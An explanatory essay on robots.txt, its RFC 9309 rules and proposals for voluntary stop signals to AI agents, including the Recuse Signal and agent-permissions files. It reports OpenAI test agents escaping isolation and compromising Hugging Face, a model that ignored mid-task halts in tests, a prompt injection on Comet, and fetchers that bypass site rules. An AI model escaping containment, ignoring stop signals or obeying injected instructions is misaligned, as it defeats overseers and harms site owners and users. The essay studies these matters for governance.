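# Robots.txt and voluntary stop signals for AI agents

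## How robots.txt works and what an emergency stop would need

Robots.txt is a plain text file that a website's owner places at the root of the site, for example at example.com/robots.txt, to ask automated visitors to keep out of some or all of its pages. The convention, formally called the Robots Exclusion Protocol, dates from 1994, and search engines adopted it early. Compliance has always been voluntary. A program that ignores the file can still fetch the pages it was asked to avoid, unless the site blocks it by some other means.

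Robots.txt has recently become a model for stop signals, which are machine-readable messages asking an AI agent to withdraw or stop. AI agents are language-model systems that take actions through tools such as a browser or a command line, with limited human involvement. They now log in to servers, query databases and call outside services. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) proposed a standard stop signal that a server could send to an agent, and presented it as a robots.txt for live access. The larger hope is that many independent parties could each send a stop signal, and that a harmful agent would halt wherever it received one. Robots.txt is the longest trial so far of a voluntary signal to machines, though its inventor, Koster, meant it to solve a much smaller problem.

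### A file for overloaded servers

Martijn Koster, a webmaster at the British company Nexor, listed every known robot when the web was small enough for one person to do so. Robots, also called spiders or wanderers, were programs that moved through the web by following links. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked anyone planning a new one to reconsider, because many already existed and robots strained networks and servers all over the world. Gary Illyes, a Google engineer who later helped to standardise the protocol, wrote in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2024) that the idea for it arose because crawlers then overwhelmed Koster's own site.

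On 25 February 1994, Koster proposed a standard in *Important*, a message to the mailing list for discussing the web's technology (Koster, 1994). The standard required no change to servers, browsers or protocols, and he called it only "a partial solution". He wanted to avoid debating whether robots were good or bad. He said the major robot writers favoured the plan, so he foresaw no fundamental problems.

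By 30 June a majority of robot authors on a specialist mailing list had agreed on a text. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists the problems that prompted it. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had followed endless trees of generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. A single file at a fixed address was practical because any existing server could host it and a robot could retrieve the whole policy with one request. The document also states that nobody enforces the standard and that future robots may not use it. On 3 July, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used the file or that their authors had promised to support it soon. Koster had proposed the standard himself, and his count covers a small community whose members could write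 to one another when a robot misbehaved.

For the next 25 years the protocol had no official status, and Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) noted that developers had interpreted it in somewhat different ways. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the protocol as RFC 9309, a Proposed Standard. The RFC, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), kept the 1994 method and added precise rules for matching, errors and caching. Koster's three co-authors worked at Google.

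### How a compliant crawler reads the file

RFC 9309 concerns crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, today mostly for a search index or for training data. Suppose a site publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/

User-agent: TrainingBot
Disallow: /
```

Each block, called a group, has one or more lines naming crawlers, followed by the rules for them. A crawler called ExampleBot downloads the file and looks for its own name, ignoring capitalization. It finds the middle group and applies only the rules there. The group with the asterisk is a fallback for crawlers that no other group names, so ExampleBot may fetch pages under /drafts/ even though the owner has closed them to all other crawlers. To keep ExampleBot out too, the owner has to repeat the /drafts/ rule in ExampleBot's group.

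ExampleBot then compares each address it wants with the rules in its group. The address /archive/1998.html begins with /archive/, so the "Disallow" line applies and the crawler doesn't fetch the page. The address /archive/press/june.html matches both lines. Under the standard, the most specific rule applies, meaning the longest one. Since /archive/press/ has 15 characters and /archive/ has 9, the "Allow" line applies and the crawler may fetch the page. If an "Allow" rule and a "Disallow" rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow "Allow". It may also fetch any page that matches no rule.

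A crawler called NewsBot has no group of its own, so it follows the asterisk group and skips /drafts/. Without an asterisk group, no rules would apply to it. TrainingBot may fetch only robots.txt, which is always open to crawlers.

The crawler does all of this matching itself. The server sends the same file to every visitor, and its owner does not learn which group a visitor picked. Operators, the companies or people who run crawlers or agents, also choose the names. A well-behaved crawler includes its name in its user-agent string, the label a visiting program gives itself in each web request, but a site cannot tell from the string alone whether it is accurate.

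### Missing files, server errors and old copies

If a server answers a request for robots.txt with a status code between 400 and 499, the crawler may access anything on the server. This range includes "404 Not Found", so a missing file counts as permission. It also includes "403 Forbidden", so a server that blocks access to robots.txt leaves a compliant crawler free to fetch everything else, which is probably the opposite of what its owner wanted.

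If the server instead returns an error code between 500 and 599, or the network fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure lasts a long time (the standard gives thirty days as an example), the crawler may treat robots.txt as missing or keep using an old copy.

Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt. They should not use it for more than 24 hours unless the file has become unreachable, but in internet standards "should not" is weaker than "must not". An owner who closes a site to crawlers at noon may therefore still get visits from fully compliant ones until noon the next day.

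Koster and colleagues state that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." They warn that listing a path in the file makes its existence public, and say that an owner who wants to control access should use a real security measure such as HTTP authentication, which requires credentials before the server releases a page. The many capitalised MUSTs in the text define what counts as following the protocol, but the introduction says only that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules.

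*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Thomson, 2026), an IETF draft, would update RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, so that site owners can also state how others may use a page after fetching it.

### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

*The Web Robots FAQ*, from the early years of the protocol, defined a robot as a program that retrieves a document and then recursively retrieves all the documents it references. Ordinary browsers were not robots under this definition, because a human operates them and they do not follow links on their own. For a long time, nearly every program that accessed the web fit clearly into one of these two categories.

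AI products have produced visitors that fit neither category. A user-triggered fetcher is a program that fetches a page because a person asked an AI product a question or gave it a task. When somebody pastes an address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, a human is behind the request and the program does not fetch pages recursively. But the human never operates anything on the site, and the program belongs to a company that may send millions of such requests. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, recorded an early example. Nilay Patel, editor of The Verge, asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his own articles and got an invented summary, because The Verge's robots.txt excluded ChatGPT's browsing mode. A user might understandably object when robots.txt blocks a fetch they requested.

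Agents do more than fetch pages. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, defines an agentic system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement, and distinguishes it from a chatbot by its direct access to code, shells, file systems, browsers and outside services. Such an agent often uses a person's credentials, and Munirathinam points out that the server then cannot distinguish the agent from that person. Much of an agent's work also doesn't involve robots.txt, because a program that opens a remote command line on a server or queries a database has no reason to request a file of crawling rules.

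### What an emergency stop needs

An emergency stop is meant to end harmful activity quickly, even if a task is unfinished, whereas a line in robots.txt expresses a standing preference about access to pages. Perez recounts an emergency that illustrates the difference. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' cyber capabilities, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

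An emergency stop has to be addressed to someone. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so it could not have told the responsible operator to shut the agents down. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could still have posted a notice on its own machines to all automated visitors, much like the asterisk group in robots.txt.

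An emergency stop also needs a sender with authority. Robots.txt easily meets this requirement because whoever can place a file at the root of a server runs that server, and the rules apply only there. Ordering an agent to abandon its task altogether affects its operator and its user, who may object. Perez separates three questions: who may stop a system, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. All three came up in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known.

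Letting anyone trigger an emergency stop does not ensure that people will use it when they should. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, but Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026 in which riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. People can also press the button without cause. The risk of misuse is worse for software because the stop signal is only text. Munirathinam concedes that a malicious server could send one to manipulate an agent, so a receiver would need some way to check who sent it.

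An emergency stop signal has to reach an agent quickly. Crawlers fetch robots.txt on their own schedule, and a site owner can't push a change to a crawler that still holds yesterday's copy. A day's delay does little harm when the complaint is about crawling an archive, but an agent can erase a file system in far less time.

A stop order needs more than a list of paths to define its scope. It must specify which activity has to stop, on which systems, and what the agent should leave behind. Perez compares this to shutting down a process plant, where trained staff follow a sequence because an abrupt shutdown can cause the release they are trying to prevent. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in "a safe state", but does not define the term. Even a clearly defined scope can be impossible to carry out. For example, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality,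 so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The stop must reach sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of its work. Munirathinam's specification requires an agent that receives a halt to issue no further commands, queries, tool calls or sub-tasks. This prevents the agent from handing out new work, but helpers already running as separate processes would continue unless the agent or its harness (the software around a language model that passes its tool calls out and the results back) passes the halt along. Perez treats the spread of agentic activity over models, tools, cloud services and users as the central difficulty, because a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Halting only one of the 1,200 agents exchanging messages would have achieved little.

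Last, somebody has to decide when work may resume. A "Disallow" line stands until the owner deletes it, and usually does little harm in the meantime. But halting an agent may hold up a hospital's scheduling or leave a database migration half-finished. Munirathinam's format has an optional expiry field, which helps, but an expiry date is a poor test of whether the danger has passed. In Anthropic's case, access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

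### At the door and in the middle of a task

Robots.txt is almost entirely an access-time signal, one that an agent receives before it starts work on a site or server. A mid-task halt reaches an agent that is already working. Robots.txt comes closest to this when a crawler refreshes its copy of the file during a long crawl, finds a new rule and drops the remaining pages.

Munirathinam's proposal, the Recuse Signal, treats the two moments separately. When an agent connects, the server can send "deny" (withdraw), "throttle" (proceed slowly) or "warn" (advice only). The signal appears in the pre-authentication banner on a remote login and as a notice on a database connection. An agent that cannot interpret the signal must treat it as "deny" and withdraw. Under RFC 9309, by contrast, a crawler follows the lines it can parse and may fetch anything those lines don't disallow.

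A further directive, "halt", applies to an agent that is already running. Since the server cannot interrupt the agent's reasoning, it puts the halt in whatever the agent reads next, such as the output of its next command, a notice on its next query, or a header on the next web response. The agent must then stop, may complete only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state, and should report to its operator what it did and why it stopped. The specification explicitly excludes an unfinished task as a reason to continue.

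That clause addresses the main practical difference between stopping an agent before it enters a system and stopping it mid-task. An agent loses nothing by turning back before it enters. Mid-task, it has instructions to finish, which compete with a halt message that may be buried in a page of disk statistics. In Munirathinam's tests on remote logins, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials when it met the signal at login, but stopped in none of 20 when the halt appeared in its command output. Stopping midway can also do damage that turning back cannot, so a mid-task halt needs a notion of a safe state, unlike a "Disallow" line.

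There are three main views on voluntary stop signals. One is that they are worth having because they are easy to publish and many operators and agents will follow them. For example, CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* reported that the large AI companies pledged at the end of October 2026 to honour a single opt-out from AI training. Others argue that a site's signals do not bind an agent working for a person, since the agent stands in for its user much as a browser does. The harshest view, for which Perez supplies much of the argument, is that a request stops nothing unless it is backed by an enforced stop that does not depend on the agent's own choice, such as blocking its requests, revoking its credentials or terminating its process.

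## The case for voluntary signals

Supporters of voluntary signals accept that hostile programs will ignore them, but argue that the signals can guide operators and agents that would follow a site's rules if they knew them. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish compliant agents, which follow a site's policies while working for a user, from rule-breaking ones. They suspect that, like large search crawlers, many agents would comply if sites gave them rules. Sites that can't tell helpful agents from harmful traffic now tend to block both, shutting out accessibility tools and research assistants along with scrapers. If sites published rules for agents, they could block only the agents that break them.

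### Cost, information and reputation

Publishing a signal takes no login system, no access keys to issue and renew, and no approval from a central body. Small sites and personal blogs often lack the resources for anything more complex. Many sites have already written rules for AI crawlers. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that by July 2025 almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had rules for AI crawlers. Compliance also takes little effort for crawler developers, because they worked out how to read robots.txt long ago.

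A signal also gives a willing operator information it would otherwise lack. The IETF draft *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025) notes that an operator might be happy to follow a site's guidance, but the site needs a clear way to express its preferences. Blocking is a poor substitute because a firewall that refuses a request doesn't show the agent what it may do instead, so the agent has to guess. *aipref update* explains that a site owner who can state a preference in standard terms doesn't need to know what every crawler is for, and that crawlers introduced later can interpret the same statement. That would be useful in an emergency, when a site may not know whose agents it is dealing with.

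The third argument is that a public rule makes violations easier to see. An operator can't plausibly claim not to know about a file that anyone can read. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Phil Andraos of Reuters said that publishing a list of approved bots creates a benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping. Marro and colleagues expect software defaults to add pressure. If the common toolkits for building agents checked a site's rules automatically, developers would have to switch the check off to ignore the rules, and a company that did so would risk harm to its reputation and possibly legal trouble. But a public rule exposes an offender only if the site can work out who visited, and user-agent strings are easy to fake.

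### Why search engines complied

Large search engines followed robots.txt for decades because it suited them. They crawled sites to build an index, and the index sent readers back to those sites. An engine that ignored owners' wishes risked losing access to pages it needed, and many of the pages that owners closed, such as endless automatically generated ones, were probably worth little in search results. Marro and colleagues argue that compliance by the major crawlers kept the harm from rule-breakers tolerable. They treat scrapers as the counterexample, since a scraper that wants as much data as possible gains nothing by holding back. On their account, a published file can only help parties coordinate when their incentives already align.

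AI companies have less reason to keep to the old bargain. Cloudflare is a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors and can refuse requests. It compared how often companies' crawlers fetched pages with how often those companies' services sent visitors back. In June 2025, Google fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. Cloudflare cautions that it may miss visits from mobile and desktop apps, which could inflate the ratios, but this probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. AI companies that comply today do so mainly for other reasons, such as their reputation, the threat of blocking, and pressure from courts and regulators.

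### One entry against AI training

Under those pressures, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced plans on 30 October 2026 to honour a shared robots.txt entry that sites can use to refuse AI training, and Anthropic said it had started work on supporting it. Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards, wrote the proposal and submitted it to the IETF the same day.

The entry addresses a real nuisance. Site owners have had to name each company's crawlers separately and keep up as new ones appear. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counted blocks on 63 AI user-agent names across 509 sites. About half the sites blocked none of them, and about a quarter blocked 21 or more. Under Kelley's proposal, a site could replace a long list of training rules with this:

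```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The site in this example opts out of AI training everywhere except in its press kit. The name in the first line is a "policy token", which stands for a purpose and doesn't have to be any crawler's name. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the existing robots.txt grammar, including the rule that the longest match wins. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, sees this as the main advantage over an earlier working-group draft, because many crawlers already in use could read the entry sooner.

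The new scheme does not use the "User-agent: *" group as a fallback, so a site that blocks all crawlers this way expresses no preference about training. A file without the token expresses no preference either, and Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* notes that this includes every robots.txt file published before the proposal.

The four companies will start at different times and apply the entry differently:

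| Company | Start | How it will apply the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work has begun, with no completion date | Existing crawler controls stay in place |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Covers "foundational generative AI training"; existing controls stay |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Covers training, with a separate page-level setting for AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 (planned) | Counts as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site has a rule for that name |

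Google-Extended is a name that sites can use in robots.txt to keep their content out of Gemini. It controls both training and grounding in Gemini's apps, which means giving the model page content while it answers a question. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that a site that objects only to training could therefore also disappear from Gemini's cited answers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's participation as voluntary.

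The commitment is narrower than some news coverage suggested. Kelley's draft states that the token "is not a directive for crawling behavior", so crawlers may keep fetching every page, although Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* reported that the entry would block crawlers that gather training data. A crawler that collects only for training may skip pages it can't use, but doesn't have to. The draft also lets private agreements override the signal. "Training" means changing the learned parameters of a generative model, which leaves out search, grounding and models that only classify or rank. The entry doesn't affect content companies have already collected, and a site can't use it to stop an agent or restrict what the agent does there.

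The entry isn't an official standard either. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and Cooper says people submit more than 1,000 a year. This one expires in May 2027 unless Kelley renews it. Cooper thinks its formal status may hardly matter once the largest search and AI companies support it. But in Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, accused those companies of forcing through a de facto standard that falls far short of what content owners need.

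I would be wrong to credit goodwill alone for the pledge.

Most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences. Google says the shared entry fits that code. Meta called the signal "an important step" but has not committed to it. Still, four competitors backed a single signal on the day its author submitted it, which suggests that companies can agree quickly on a signal that places little burden on them. A signal that made them abandon paying customers' tasks would be a greater burden.

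### From reading pages to acting on them

Robots.txt can close a path, but it can't let a travel assistant check which seats are free while forbidding it to pay for one. Marro and colleagues propose a file for such cases, agent-permissions.json, which a site places at a fixed address. A single page can also link to its own version, which overrides the site-wide file. Leaving out the required metadata, such as the format's version, an airline's file might look like this:

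```
{
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#seat-search",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": {
          "max_requests": 10,
          "window_seconds": 3600
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#pay",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    },
    {
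      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": ".no-agent",
      "allowed": false
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Reserve seats the user has not requested."
    }
  ]
}
```

Each resource rule combines a verb, which names a type of action, with a selector, the notation web designers use to identify parts of a page. In this example, an agent may submit the seat-search form up to ten times an hour. It may click the "pay" button only if a person confirms, and it may not click anything the designer has labelled "no-agent". The site owner writes action guidelines in ordinary language because they cover behaviour that isn't tied to a single button. Another optional field can direct agents to an API, a structured interface for programs, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

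An agent's software can follow resource rules mechanically. Before each click, the program that drives the browser checks the file and blocks any forbidden action, whatever the language model has decided. Action guidelines instead go into the model's prompt, and the model may not follow them. A stop signal could be handled either way, with the software acting on it directly or the model reading it and deciding what to do. The mechanical check is more dependable, but it is still voluntary because the operator chooses whether to install it.

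A malicious site could use natural-language guidelines to manipulate an agent, as it could with stop signals. To guard against this attack, called prompt injection, Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted input. They expect the format to appeal to shops, government portals and booking services. Sites that depend on advertising have less to gain, since even an agent that follows the guidelines can reduce their revenue.

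Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose a different file, agents.txt, as part of a broader redesign of the web. They consider the robots.txt honour system inadequate and want sites to publish graduated access rules that account for an agent's purpose. In each web request, agents would declare their identity, their intent and the person they represent. A server could then limit how fast an agent works instead of refusing it. But unless someone verifies an agent's declaration, it is no more trustworthy than a user-agent string.

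There is little evidence for either file. Marro and colleagues built a Python library that applies the rules and a tool that writes the file from plain-language policies. Both tools show that the format is workable, but the researchers report no test of whether agents obey it. Bandara and colleagues list no compliance test among their contributions either. Of the proposals for acting agents discussed so far, only the Recuse Signal comes with compliance tests.

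### The problem of adoption

One objection is that websites can publish signals that nobody reads. Publishers learned this with the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). Organisations representing newspaper, magazine and book publishers announced it in October 2006 and, after a pilot, released the first version in November 2007. They wanted to express more complex permissions than robots.txt allowed, in a form that search engines could process without a person interpreting legal terms. Only one search engine, Exalead, confirmed it would adopt ACAP. In March 2008 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said it did not fit the way Google's systems worked. Google, Yahoo! and MSN then reaffirmed their support for robots.txt, and no public search engine recognises ACAP.

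In 2025, Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, an extra line for robots.txt. John Mueller of Google said that, as far as he knew, the line had "no effects whatsoever for any crawler or LLM" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

ACAP's failure is evidence against signals that senders design without the support of their intended readers. By contrast, an employee of an AI company wrote the shared training entry, and the companies that would have to follow it promised support before most sites had heard of it. That makes adoption more likely, but it also lets the readers decide what the signal covers, which is Springer's complaint. Developers of agents and harnesses would likewise have to agree to read a stop signal, and they might accept only a narrow version.

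### Why publishers bother with leaky blocks

Some publishers have tightened their robots.txt files even though they know many AI bots ignore them. In 2026 Reuters and Time switched from allowing AI bots by default to blocking all but an approved list, which at Time includes about 70 bots. Reuters uses robots.txt for its default block. Alphonse Hardel, who leads its content licensing business, told Digiday that the file strengthens the message "if you want this, let's have a conversation". Reuters has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta, and Hardel said the approach had worked before.

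Publishers' rules fit this use of robots.txt as an opening bid. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* found that 60 of 70 large publishers restricted at least one AI crawler. Thirty-nine fully blocked GPTBot, but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot, which helps sites appear in ChatGPT's search results. Many publishers seem to block the crawler that collects training data but allow the one that may send them readers.

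Lindsay Van Kirk of the magazine publisher People Inc. argues more broadly for making scraping difficult. When her company switched from a list of blocked bots to a list of allowed ones, the number of user agents it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000. She argues that even a scraper that gets through loses money if it has to wait two extra seconds or pay to route its requests through home internet connections. Enough of these delays and expenses could lead companies to negotiate.

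But her examples depend on active blocking, because a line in robots.txt doesn't slow down a crawler that ignores it. Friction also works best against a business that fetches pages millions of times, because small costs add up. An agent deleting files may need only one successful command, and the server's owner has no reason to negotiate over it.

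## The case that an agent working for a person is not bound

Some programs skip robots.txt under a published policy. Several AI companies argue that the file applies to crawlers, and that a program fetching a page at a person's request is only browsing for that person.

### The browser argument

The history of the protocol supports this view. RFC 9309 concerns crawlers, and *The Web Robots FAQ* did not count human-operated browsers as robots. When someone asks an assistant to summarise one article, the assistant's fetcher requests that page once. If the same person opened the article in Chrome, Chrome would not check robots.txt, and nobody would expect it to. In *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, Kozak (2024) thought that a dispute over the AI search company Perplexity might come down to what "crawler" means in the RFC, and suggested that fetching for users may need separate rules.

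The argument also rests on the principle that web software should serve its users first. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, describes a long-running conflict between sites that want browsers to show pages exactly as designed and users who want control over what they see. Browser developers mostly side with users, which is why they call a browser a "user agent". A browser can block advertisements, translate a page or pass it to a screen reader without the site's permission. The World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, tells developers in its design principles to "always put user needs above all". On this view, letting a language model click and type for the user is just another browser feature.

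Online shopping shows why users might want an agent that a site's owner dislikes. Amazon places some products in its search results because sellers have paid for the position. An agent can skip those and rank the rest by what its user wants. Educated Guesswork warns that if a site's terms of service could dictate how agents behave, they could also forbid ad blockers. Even Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots, now describes an agent as "truly a user's agent".

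### What the companies say

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic state their policies in documentation for site owners. Search Engine Journal reports Perplexity's.

| Company | Fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply", because a user initiated the action |
| Google | User-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent | They "generally ignore" the rules, because a user requested the fetch |
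| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores the file, for the same reason |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | "May bypass" the rules, because it performs fetches that users requested |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Honours the file |

OpenAI adopted its exemption on 9 December 2025. Until then, its documentation had applied robots.txt controls to all three of its main bots, including ChatGPT-User. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, noticed that the company had dropped ChatGPT-User from the sentence about those controls. The phrase "may not apply" leaves site owners unsure when the rules do apply. OpenAI is much clearer about its crawlers, and tells advertisers that if robots.txt disallows access, "crawling will stop immediately".

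Google's exemption predates its agents. In May 2024, Google's examples of exempt programs were a tool for verifying site ownership and a feature for retrieving news feeds. Its documentation still says that fetchers "typically make a single request on behalf of a user". Google added Google-Agent to the list of exempt fetchers on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land. Google-Agent navigates websites and performs actions at a user's request, but it has the same exemption as the programs that preview links in chat messages and read pages aloud.

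Meta has broadened its exemption too. In 2024 it said its fetcher performed "user-initiated fetches of individual links". Meta now adds "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities" to the description, including helping AI complete tasks on websites. A company can evaluate its own product without any user waiting for an answer, so this part of the exemption is hard to defend as browsing on someone's behalf.

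Anthropic's policy shows that a company can run a user-triggered fetcher and still follow robots.txt. If a site disallows Claude-User, Claude can't retrieve its pages to answer a user's question. Anthropic also says its bots won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. The policy covers Claude-User and Anthropic's training and search crawlers, while a separate document covers Claude-Agent, the hosted browser that Claude uses to complete tasks for people.

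In Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Perplexity replied publicly, in a statement quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*, that user-driven agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" and use the content immediately to answer that person. This defense is narrower than a claim that anything done for a user is exempt, and many agents would not fit its description.

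### Where the comparison holds and where it weakens

A person who pastes in a link and waits for a summary meets Perplexity's description, as does someone who has Google read a page aloud. Both chose the page and will use the result at once, and the site receives about as much traffic as it would from a browser. Refusing such requests would mainly inconvenience the reader.

Two common objections to this case are weak. One is that the company must be the visitor because the language model runs on its servers. But in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, requests to websites come from the user's own machine, and Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity could ship a less powerful model to run there too. The other objection is that agents deprive sites of advertising income. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement on a page signals that the page's owner wanted a person to see it, PPC Land reports.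 But ad blockers in ordinary browsers also keep people from seeing advertisements.

The comparison weakens when the person hasn't chosen the page. Someone who asks for the best electric bicycle under €2,000 doesn't name a website, so the assistant decides which ones to open. In an ordinary search, the engine's crawler follows robots.txt when it reads pages in advance, and the person then picks a result. An agent that opens ten results, follows links from each and moves on to other sites behaves much more like the recursive robot in the old FAQ, even though a person started it.

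The case weakens further when the person is no longer present. In October 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Duet, an agent that works in the background. It runs on a virtual machine with its own browser and checks a user's connected accounts every few hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) says Duet uses the browser for websites that lack a direct connection to Claude, and names OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot as competitors. An instruction given to such an agent in October might lead it to visit a site in December. The user asked for the work, but no human is operating the browser at that moment, and the definition of a robot left out browsers because a human operates them.

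A site also can't assume that an agent's requests reflect its user's wishes. Educated Guesswork concedes that the company behind an AI browser could send its own commands through it, using a customer's machine for purposes the customer never requested. Outsiders can also take over an agent by prompt injection, as researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, demonstrated on Comet. In their test, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page containing hidden instructions, and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email. Ordinary browsers have security holes too, but they don't treat a page's text as possible instructions. A site that told a hijacked agent to stop would be protecting the user.

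The principle is also incomplete, because it mostly concerns what happens to a page after the site has delivered it. Mozilla's statement of the principle, which Educated Guesswork quotes, gives individuals "the final say in how the site is interpreted". Hiding an advertisement is a way of interpreting a page, but placing an order or deleting a file changes something on someone else's computer. Sites already refuse ordinary browsers through login pages, rate limits and banned accounts, so they could also turn away an agent with the same standing as a browser. The browser argument gives a good reason to think robots.txt wasn't written for these agents, but it doesn't show that they may ignore a signal written for them.

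### Whose stop comes first

Companies could still extend the exemption to stop signals. An agent would then continue whenever its user's instruction conflicted with a site's stop signal, and no third party could use a signal to stop it. Limiting the exemption to agents that work for someone would hardly help, because nearly every agent starts with a task from a person or company. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face began with a test that OpenAI gave them.

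Munirathinam's Recuse Signal takes the opposite approach. Its halt applies even to unfinished work, so the server's refusal overrides the user's instruction. Operators and public bodies may also want to make the final decision, and there is a case for each of them, as well as for the server and the user.

The user knows the purpose of the task and has to live with the result. Users also have reason to distrust a site's refusal, because the site may profit from steering them. But a user may be asleep when an agent goes wrong, may not understand what it is doing, or may have told it to cause the harm.

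An operator can see problems across many users and halt every copy of an agent at once. Operators already overrule users in some matters. Anthropic's Claude Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even if its user approves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). A business that deploys an agent can have similar powers over its staff. The Decoder's *Claude Code now has a built-in browser* says organisations can limit Anthropic's coding agent to approved external sites or disable its browser tools. The drawbacks are that an operator earns money when agents finish their tasks and may learn of trouble late, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face intrusion.

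A site's owner often notices damage first, as Hugging Face did, and has the clearest right to decide what happens there. But site owners compete with the companies whose agents visit them, and a retailer could send a stop signal to every shopping agent except its own.

A public body, such as a regulator, has no business of its own to protect, and it can act when harm spreads across many sites. But it would usually depend on others to notice the harm, and its orders can be too broad, like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

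The worry about rival products is serious because a site can easily present a commercial objection as a safety concern. Amazon once warned its customers that Honey, a browser extension that finds coupons, was a "security risk". In its lawsuit over Comet, Amazon complains of both security risks and a worse shopping experience. These are different reasons for stopping an agent, and an agent that received only a halt message couldn't tell which one applied.

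Browser makers have faced similar exclusion. Many sites disable features for browsers whose user-agent string they don't recognise, so browser companies learned to imitate one another. Chrome's string still contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi, a smaller browser, mostly sends Chrome's string unchanged. A request from ChatGPT's agent that Willison inspected in August 2025 also carried an ordinary Chrome string, along with a separate cryptographic signature. A robots.txt group can't single out an agent that doesn't give its own name. If retailers used stop signals to keep out competitors, developers would have a strong incentive to disguise their agents or make them ignore the signals, and real emergency stops would then fail too.

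Limiting what a site's halt can do would reduce the temptation. The halt could require an agent to leave that server but let it continue its task elsewhere, such as at another shop. It could also cover only actions that change something, such as placing an order or deleting a file, and leave the agent free to read prices. A dominant retailer could still hurt a rival by refusing orders from the rival's agents. And an emergency stop limited to changes would not stop an agent from stealing data, which can do plenty of harm and only requires reading.

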